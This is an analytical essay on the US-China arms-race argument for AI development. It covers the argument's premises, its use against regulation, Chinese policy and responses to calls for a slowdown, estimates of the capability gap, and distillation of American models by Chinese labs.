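# The arms-race argument for AI development: China, restraint, and the analogies used to test it

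## The argument and its four premises

The arms-race argument for AI development is that the United States and its allies should keep building advanced AI because China will build it anyway and a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Since about 2017, American politicians of both parties and the heads of several large AI companies have used versions of it against proposals ranging from privacy law to a complete halt in AI development.

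Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and what it may lead to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every cognitive field. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims conflict with theirs. It would harm the country that built the system as well as its rivals, so a country could win the race and still be harmed by it.

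In numbered form, the argument is:

1. China will go on developing advanced AI whatever the West does.
2. If the West slows down, China will take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
4. The danger that speed adds for everyone does not outweigh this.

So the West should continue at or near full speed.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated premise 1 briefly in September 2026: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Companies reason the same way about each other. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes a "veneer of inevitability" around AGI, the idea that if one firm doesn't build it, another will. The most important words in premise 1 are "whatever the West does", which exclude the possibility that Beijing would slow down if Washington did, and that American speed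 is part of what makes China hurry. If American speed does have that effect, the result is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that talk of a race creates such a dilemma, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real. If that is right, premise 1 may be true today partly because people have acted on it.

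Premise 2 depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. The lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, which analysts usually give in months. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how close China was, and Altman put the American lead at "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025). If the lead were six months, then other things equal, a one-month delay for testing would leave the United States in front, but a two-year halt would not. Showing that a halt would lose the lead therefore doesn't show that any delay would.

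Premise 3 has strong and mild versions. Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Taken literally, that requires something close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates several claims that are usually combined here: that some AI system could give a state such an advantage, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is still America's best option once rivals react. Most debate concerns the last claim and takes the others for granted.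 The mild version requires only that better technology bring ordinary military and economic benefits, but it can justify much less risk. Both versions compare two possible leaders and leave open whether both countries would have been better off without the race.

Premise 4 often goes unstated, and its defenders do not all mean the same thing by it. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into military systems, he accepted that the danger was real but argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson), where alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and those of people. President Trump mostly denies the danger. In September 2026 he told reporters that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen", though he also said that winning would help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump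 downplays the need to check AI development*). New evidence of danger would count heavily against Trump's denial, but Hegseth could accept much of it and still think that moving too slowly was riskier.

### Four conclusions from the same premises

People use these premises to support at least four conclusions: do not stop, do not regulate, go as fast as possible, and slow down only within the lead. The premises do not support all four equally well, and a little notation shows why. Compare any faster course with a slower one. Let Δq be the amount by which the faster course lowers the probability of a Chinese lead, and H the harm of a Chinese lead relative to an American one. Let Δr be the amount by which the faster course raises the probability of a catastrophe for everyone, and C the harm of that catastrophe. The faster course is better when

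Δq × H > Δr × C.

Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that Δq is large, premise 3 amounts to the claim that H is large, and premise 4 is the inequality itself. But Δq and Δr depend on which policies are being compared. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose C is ten times as large as H. A halt by the West alone might raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 60 percentage points and cut the chance of catastrophe by only 5, because China would continue. In units of H, the expected loss is 0.6 and the expected gain is 0.5, so halting would be a mistake. A rule requiring three months of safety tests might raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 2 points and cut the chance of catastrophe by 3. The expected loss is then 0.02 and the expected gain is 0.3, so the rule would be worth having. Someone who accepts the argument against a halt can therefore still reject it as an argument against regulation.

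| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not stop | All four, with premise 4 tested against a full halt | Little: a long halt would use up any modest lead |
| Do not regulate | All four, with premise 4 tested against each proposed rule | Rules must cost enough time to threaten the lead |
| Go as fast as possible | All four, with premise 4 tested against every small reduction in speed | Each extra month of lead must be worth having |
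| Slow only within the lead | Premises 1, 2 and 3 | Premise 4 must fail for delays shorter than the lead, and someone must be able to measure the lead |

"Go as fast as possible" is the most demanding of the four. A country that would stay ahead even at a slower pace gains from extra speed only if a longer lead is more useful than a shorter one. "Slow only within the lead" is close to what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026. It uses the first three premises to limit how far to slow, and it suits people who fear both China and losing control of AI.

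### The argument in use, 2017 to 2026

American worry about an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article cites New Yorker reporting that Altman told US intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute's timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* shows that by April 2023, when a pause in AI development was being proposed, Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, were claiming that a pause would strengthen competitors like China.

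Altman's testimony shows that the premises do not lead to a single conclusion. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he warned that "a peril" of regulation was that American industry would slow down and let China "or somebody else" move faster, a remark Mateusz reproduces from a Foreign Affairs article. At the same hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he also asked for a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale, tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and independent audits. Two years later, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", a senator asked him about a much smaller step, letting the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," he replied, though he said it could be helpful, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. In September 2026 he publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

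Mateusz writes that the argument rose to its present prominence in 2024, when the supposed prize grew from commercial and military advantage to control of the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI for a decisive advantage over the United States. Premise 1 needs such evidence. Mateusz adds that following the recommendation might start the race the commission thought it was responding to.

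The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Its opening line places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance", but the meaning of "winning" had changed by then. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden came to fear that China would reach AGI first and seize a lasting advantage. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. This change weakens the argument. If AGI is far off, loss of control is a more distant danger, which helps premise 4, but a Chinese lead then mainly affects market share and ordinary military strength, so premise 3 can no longer depend on the threat of world domination.

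All the main forms of the argument appeared within a few days of September 2026. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the 12th. Trump answered on the 13th that "whoever wins AI wins". The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us" and said that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session (KMUW, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also told interviewers that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", so he cannot have thought that every rule would lose the race. On the 15th, Bessent told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" and described the administration's aim as "the optimal growth rate" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

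Meanwhile, the administration was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September. By November the two governments had a dialogue that covered model testing and serious incidents but included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The talks are consistent with premise 1 because they do not limit the pace of development.

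### Use against regulation

Much of the argument's political use has been against rules that would not have stopped AI development. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would help China, and their ties to large technology companies became public within about a week. The AI Now Institute finds the same reasoning in the campaigns against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

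The argument was next used against rules on AI itself. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made a similar case in Congress, without success. OpenAI's submission to the White House that year mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and gave competition with Beijing as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. But the rivalry does not always benefit the industry. AI Now observes that it also produced export controls that closed a large market to American chip companies such as Nvidia.

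Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines this use of the argument most directly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He grants that AI raises real security problems but says deregulation would solve them only if the speed gained produced a lasting lead, rules slowed innovation substantially, and the lead made the country safer than oversight would have. He rejects all three conditions, arguing that capabilities spread within months, well-designed rules often help innovation, and racing without regulation spreads cyber and biological dangers and ends in AGI that nobody can control.

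Abiri's second point matters most for the conclusion "do not regulate", because the other conclusions don't depend on it. His evidence is also weakest on this point. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and the effects of a limit on car emissions are a poor guide to how a licensing scheme would affect a frontier laboratory. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* makes the narrower claim that the United States can keep its lead without giving up effective governance. That seems easier to defend, since it requires only that some worthwhile rules do little to slow American AI development.

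Abiri finds a comparable pattern in Beijing. China's final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. The Chinese government deliberates in private, and Abiri acknowledges that he has to infer its reasons from speeches and successive drafts.

The arms-race argument could be right even if companies use it as a lobbying device, because a company's profit from a claim about Chinese AI has no effect on what Chinese laboratories are doing. Transformer, though critical, accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The article also discloses that Transformer's own main funder supported organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy on China. The companies that now want to slow down have also been accused of self-interest. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump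 will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sacks said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect established firms from newer rivals, and suggested that it was motivated by fear of product-liability suits. Yet he also told the companies that he would support them if they chose to slow down on their own. By premises 2 and 3, a voluntary slowdown at the leading American laboratories should set the country back as many months as a compulsory one, unless other American firms filled the gap, so his objection seems to be to regulation more than to lost speed.

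A speaker's motive does matter when listeners cannot check his claims. The officials who were told in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" had good reason to ask for evidence, and some reason to discount the claim, because the man making it was asking them for billions.

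## What China says and does about advanced AI

People who say that China "will build it anyway" may mean that China will go on developing AI, that it is racing to superintelligence, or that it would keep its present pace if the United States stopped. Hardly anyone disputes that China will go on developing AI. Whether it is racing to superintelligence is contested, and the answer may differ between the government and the companies. Premise 1 is the third claim, but nobody has observed how China would respond because the United States has not stopped.

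If the West halted AI development for long enough, China would overtake it just by working steadily, even if it never thought about superintelligence. Showing that China isn't racing therefore doesn't refute premise 1, though it does weaken the case for urgency. If China is in no special hurry, the West has more time for testing, and China may be more willing to accept a limit that binds both sides.

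### Government policy

The government's "AI Plus" programme is mainly about using AI. John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive, described it in December 2026 as a strategy to promote AI adoption across industries, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong to keep pushing into emerging markets to reinforce gateway role*. The passage of the 15th Five-Year Plan that Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau (2026) quoted has a similar emphasis. It calls for more work on the "Digital China Initiative" and a higher level of "digital and intelligent development" and, like Lee's description, does not mention AGI.

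Chinese scholars and state media present this as a deliberate choice. Zheng Yongnian, a dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, contrasts an American "elite route", focused on AGI and costly frontier models, with a Chinese "mass route" of cheaper models built for particular uses. He calls the two complementary, according to China Policy's *AI follows a ‘mass route’ with stronger application potential*. Yang's *China’s AI strategy hailed* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports similar praise from speakers at a Hong Kong forum, who thought the push for adoption was helping China take the lead. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants at an Asia-Pacific ministerial forum, hosted by China in Chengdu in July 2026, said the next challenge was to turn the technology into benefits for businesses and communities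 rather than to develop more powerful models.

These remarks are decent evidence of China's priorities but poor evidence of any limits on its AI development. A government can promote AI in factories and hospitals while its laboratories work towards AGI, and the same data centres serve both purposes. Most of the remarks also come from public events where the speakers had good reason to talk about shared benefits.

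Abroad, Beijing presents itself as the sponsor of cooperation. It published a plan for global AI governance in 2025, and on 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech whose title called for a "just and equitable system" of governance (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). The main event at the conference was a new body for AI cooperation, WAICO, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as a programme of infrastructure and training for poorer countries. As described, WAICO is a way to spread Chinese AI and would not slow its development. A month before the conference, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not "slide into an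 arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

China regulates AI at home more than the phrase "China won't pause" might suggest. It has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The generative AI rules include the security assessments and content controls that Abiri describes. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The existing rules count against the idea that a country must give up regulation to compete. They don't show that China would accept a limit on capability, since a company can pass a content review however capable its model is.

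### Company aims

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek, which became famous for its R1 model in early 2025, gives AGI as its goal. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing company, has a roadmap to superintelligence, and press reports put the spending behind it at over $53 billion. The spending is weaker evidence of intent than the roadmap, because a cloud company has commercial reasons to spend heavily on computing whether or not superintelligence arrives. Tang Jie, the founder of the model developer Zhipu, told a summit in Beijing in January 2026 that "we should represent China to push AGI further for the world", according to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*.

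Some Chinese companies and researchers have also taken up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. The usual argument is that whoever achieves this first will gain a growing lead over everyone else, so a race would matter more here than in any other part of AI research. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, China's leading state-backed technology event, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said developers could already see a practical path to it. Chow (2026) reported her remarks in the South China Morning Post article *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, but wrote that Chinese companies and researchers were only "beginning to broach the subject", while American laboratories had already made it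 a priority.

These companies may not have the resources to do what they want. At the January summit, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years. He said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of computing to next-generation research, while in China "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". This is nearly the opposite of a national effort to reach superintelligence first, which would presumably move computing from customers to research.

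His pessimism may have been partly a lobbying tactic. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suggested that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. Chinese executives who want chips benefit from sounding far behind, much as American executives who want subsidies or lighter rules benefit from making China sound close. If the companies did have to persuade Beijing to allow in the best chips on offer, then the government was weighing speed against self-sufficiency, which suggests that reaching AGI first was not its only concern. Semafor reported that approval was likely.

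### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case against the claim that China is racing the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting geopolitical dominance. He examined Chinese public rhetoric, investment and the concentration of resources, and found no support in any of them for the idea that China was pursuing AGI in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

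Rendall and colleagues compare AI with the nuclear arms race, in which both sides hid their work and controlled the technology tightly. Neither the United States nor China yet treats AI that way. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing H200 exports under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some Americans sincerely believe the race story and that others exaggerate the Chinese threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had privileged information about a foreign danger and an interest in overstating it.

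Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reached a similar view a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI*. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight, so anyone could download the numbers that make up the trained model. The two papers share two authors and both draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the three sources are not fully independent of one another.

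Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis is about who promotes the story, but premise 1 depends on his negative finding about Chinese behaviour, and the evidence on that has shifted since 2025. Alibaba's roadmap, Tang's speech and Luo's forecast to an audience of officials all show leading Chinese developers pursuing the same technologies as their American rivals. Chinese regulators have also started to write about recursive self-improvement. Open release may not last either. Laboratory leaders told the Asia Society's observers in Shanghai that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, but public reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Rendall and colleagues take the absence of such technology controls as a sign that there is no race.

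The open release of Chinese models is weak evidence against an AI race. It does count against the idea that China's government expects the models to confer world domination, since such a government would hardly let companies give them away. But open release is also how a competitor in second place wins customers. JPMorgan analysts, whom the state-run Global Times quoted in September 2026, wrote that China was "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution", which is compatible with a very determined commercial race.

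Whether China is racing depends on the definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word for an actor whose decisions about frontier AI are driven primarily by the wish to reach AGI before others. The Chinese state does not appear to be racing by that standard, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrow thesis still holds, since there is still no good public evidence that Beijing has adopted a plan to dominate the world through superintelligence. The thesis has proved less accurate for Chinese companies, several of which want AGI for their own reasons and are moving about as fast as their chips allow. American laboratories also began pursuing AGI without a state programme, so the lack of one in China is only limited reassurance. China does seem to lack the fear, common in Washington, that finishing second would be fatal, and that fear would be the most dangerous part of the American approach for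 Beijing to copy.

### How Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

The closest thing to a test of how China would respond to an American slowdown began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and "serve the interests of no one", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Guo was condemning the way Americans talked about China, and his remark does not commit China to keeping its pace if the United States actually slowed.

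State media were more specific. A China Daily editorial published the same day called the three executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Global Times, cited experts who thought that Amodei and the politicians opposing him both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, doubted that any American company would keep to a slowdown, saying that each wanted its competitors to ease off while it carried on at full speed. Two days later, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (Global Times, 2026) argued that the same companies were still accelerating in computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares.

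The containment reading has a basis in Amodei's essay, which also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories, meaning the training of their models on the outputs of American ones. He wanted the United States to slow down only as far as its lead allowed, while acting to keep that lead. To Beijing this looks like a request to stay behind, and refusing it would not show whether China would match a restraint that applied equally to both countries.

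The September reaction shows that China will not welcome pacing combined with tighter controls, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a mutual limit. The China Daily editorial said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it praised the planned AI safety dialogue between the two governments. Ma's remark is premise 1 with the countries exchanged. He expects the Americans to keep racing regardless of what they promise, as Bessent expects of the Chinese. If each government believes this of the other, both can have an honest reason to continue even if both would prefer to slow down.

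The reaction in Hong Kong in December is harder to explain by containment alone. By then Amodei and Altman had published further essays saying that their companies had already slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman added that this had been a real competitive disadvantage. On 2 December Chinese AI experts discussed the matter at a forum on AI cooperation and governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, as the South China Morning Post reported and The Free Press Journal relayed. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which Gao opposed "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another".

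Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. His objection would also apply to a Chinese chief executive. Gao's objection was broader, since he opposed slowing AI progress in general, whoever proposed it.

This is the best public evidence for premise 1 in its full form. American companies claimed to have slowed down somewhat, and a senior Chinese adviser argued that China should not do the same. But Gao advises the government and does not speak for it. The American slowdown was also partial and voluntary, and outsiders could not check it, so the Chinese experts may not have believed in it. Gao also did not have to say what he would recommend if Washington offered to stop training larger models on condition that Beijing stopped too.

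Other reasons to expect China to continue have nothing to do with the United States. Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, together raised more than $1 billion on the stock market in one week of January 2026, and their investors expect better products. Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and other companies compete for the same Chinese customers. Tang complained in Beijing about "meaningless internal competition". An American halt would not end that rivalry. It would leave the Chinese companies without a leader to follow, but this would affect how fast they could go more than whether they wanted to continue.

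### Chinese arguments for limits

Gao accepted one kind of restriction, saying that rules should target systems able to exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei worries about similar systems, and his latest essay included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. But Gao would restrict only the dangerous type of system and leave general progress alone, while Amodei would slow the progress that might lead to such systems.

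Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one of them will cross the limits set for it. If so, Gao's method of applying a rule only to systems that have escaped their limits may act too late. A regulator would need some margin, such as tests at fixed stages of development or a slower pace near the danger point, and with that Gao's position begins to move towards pacing. Gong's proposals fall somewhere in between. He recommended following civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with steady innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. He also asked the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident, so that the channel they had announced for notifying each other of accidents could start to work.

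Official documents contain similar worries. On 14 September, the day Guo spoke of fearmongering, China released an updated AI safety framework that its standards administration had written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework says that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and that the possibility of its development outrunning human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". An American laboratory could have published the same wording, which weakens the common claim that safety is a Western concern that Beijing regards as a trick. However, a government can easily call for vigilance, and the passage sets no limit on anyone.

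At the opening of the December forum, Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, said the question about AI had shifted from what it can do to what it should do. He wanted general principles turned into clear laws, responsibilities and practical standards, according to 谢 (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. People in this group want targeted rules, testing, standards and incident reports, which is roughly what moderate Americans want too. None of them proposed a halt. So Beijing would probably reject a general slowdown but might negotiate with Washington over particular dangerous capabilities.

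### Whether racing provokes racing

American policy may be one cause of what China is doing, through the security dilemma that Arbel and Tokson describe. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argued that American companies were creating a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The companies addressed their warnings about China to officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing could hear them too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the country left behind in AI would be permanently subject to the winner, they would have to catch up with the United States or find a way to stop it.

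Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing may convince a country's rival that only racing can prevent its defeat, and may also lead the rival to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. Both effects work through beliefs, so they can occur even when winning matters less than people think. They are more confident that racing changes how a rival sees its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. They decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to do so.

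That exception is more important than it looks. In one of their illustrative tables, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that China races if the United States does, and q the probability that China races if the United States holds back. Racing is then worth

3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

to the United States, and holding back is worth

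3(1 − q) + 0q = 3 − 3q.

Holding back is better only when q, the probability that China races if America holds back, is less than two-thirds of p, the probability that China races if America does. Suppose p is 0.9. If American restraint cut the probability to 0.3, holding back would be worth 2.1 and racing 1.2. If restraint made no difference, holding back would be worth only 0.3 and racing would still be worth 1.2. The paper warns that only the order of its payoffs matters, so the two-thirds threshold is just an illustration, and that a catastrophe for everyone might be worse than a rival's victory, which would change the result. But on these payoffs, racing is always better when q equals p and both are above zero, so the case against racing depends entirely on American restraint making a Chinese race much less likely.

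China's response to American chip controls is the best available test of whether racing provokes a reaction, although an imperfect one. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "racing" to mean both trying to slow a competitor and refusing to slow oneself, and the controls are a fair example of the first part. Werner lists several Chinese responses: restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium (two metals used in chipmaking), new tax incentives, partnerships between the state and private firms, faster development of Chinese chipmaking tools, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024.

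This shows that American pressure can produce a costly Chinese response, which counts against the view that Beijing's plans are fixed. It does not show that the controls started a race to AGI. The fund was the third round of state investment in chips in ten years, and the first two came before the controls of 2022, so part of the money would probably have been spent anyway. Makers of cars, phones and weapons need Chinese chips as much as AI laboratories do. More than three years after the controls began, Lin was still describing laboratories that used most of their computing to serve customers, while Beijing was deciding whether to allow in better American chips. The response looks like a drive for independence from the United States, which a government would want for many reasons after a rival had just shown it could cut off supplies.

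The controls also reduced China's ability to develop advanced AI while increasing its motivation to do so. Lin and his colleagues named the controls as a key constraint on their work. Even if the controls made Beijing more determined, they may have slowed Chinese AI on balance for some years, so a supporter could accept everything Werner says about motives and still think them worthwhile. The tradeoff gets worse for the United States as China's own chip industry improves, because the constraint weakens while the determination remains.

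We cannot estimate q from the chip episode, because it shows how China responds to pressure, and premise 1 is about how China would respond to restraint. The September and December reactions give some reason to think q is high for the kinds of restraint American companies have offered so far, which were partial, revocable and, in Amodei's plan, tied to tighter controls on China. Rendall and colleagues think China is not racing now but may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely accepted. If they are right, q is lower today than it will be after several more years of the same rhetoric.

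## What would happen to Chinese AI if American labs slowed down

Premise 2 is that China will take the lead if the West slows down. It assumes that Chinese labs would keep up roughly their current pace, yet many people who rely on it also complain that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. mtslive's *America First* points out that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American labs might slow both countries without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones.

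Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's more careful version of the premise, that China will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead. Applying that rule requires knowing how large the lead is and how much of China's progress comes from following the United States.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and measures how long ago an American model first beat it by more than one point. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, which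 was then eight months old.

Most estimates from 2026 are close to this average. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months. In June, Sacks said six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article reports a more worrying finding from Stanford's AI Index, that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. One of Stanford's measures is Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. War on the Rocks reports that the gap there fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But votes are an imprecise measure of capability. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), although the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks. A near-tie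 on Arena is therefore compatible with a lag of several months.

Release dates also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. The writer therefore adds two months to the American lead, which is a personal estimate.

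All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The effect of a slowdown depends on the forward-looking gap, which is harder to estimate because it requires assumptions about future chips, talent and methods. Forecasters have tried to estimate it for Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu promised a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year, and the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027.

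### How Chinese laboratories draft

Chinese labs stay this close partly by what ChinaTalk calls drafting, a term from cycling for saving energy by riding behind the leader. They do this in several ways, and a slowdown would affect some of those ways more than others.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gets the most attention. It has become more valuable as American companies have moved towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning now takes more than half of their computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. A company that is behind can copy the successful attempts and skip much of the trial and error. In the article's example, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples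 from the company's most powerful model.

Helen Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that, in the most detailed company report then available, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from over 24,000 accounts (Toner 2026). By September, Anthropic was counting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. Both counts rely on Anthropic's own judgements about which customers were distilling, and the company wants Congress to outlaw the practice. But Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

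Much distillation is harmless. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones (CNAS, 2026), and Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* objects to treating what some Chinese laboratories do as what all of them do. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff that by copying Claude they could keep narrowing the gap but would find it hard to overtake it, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

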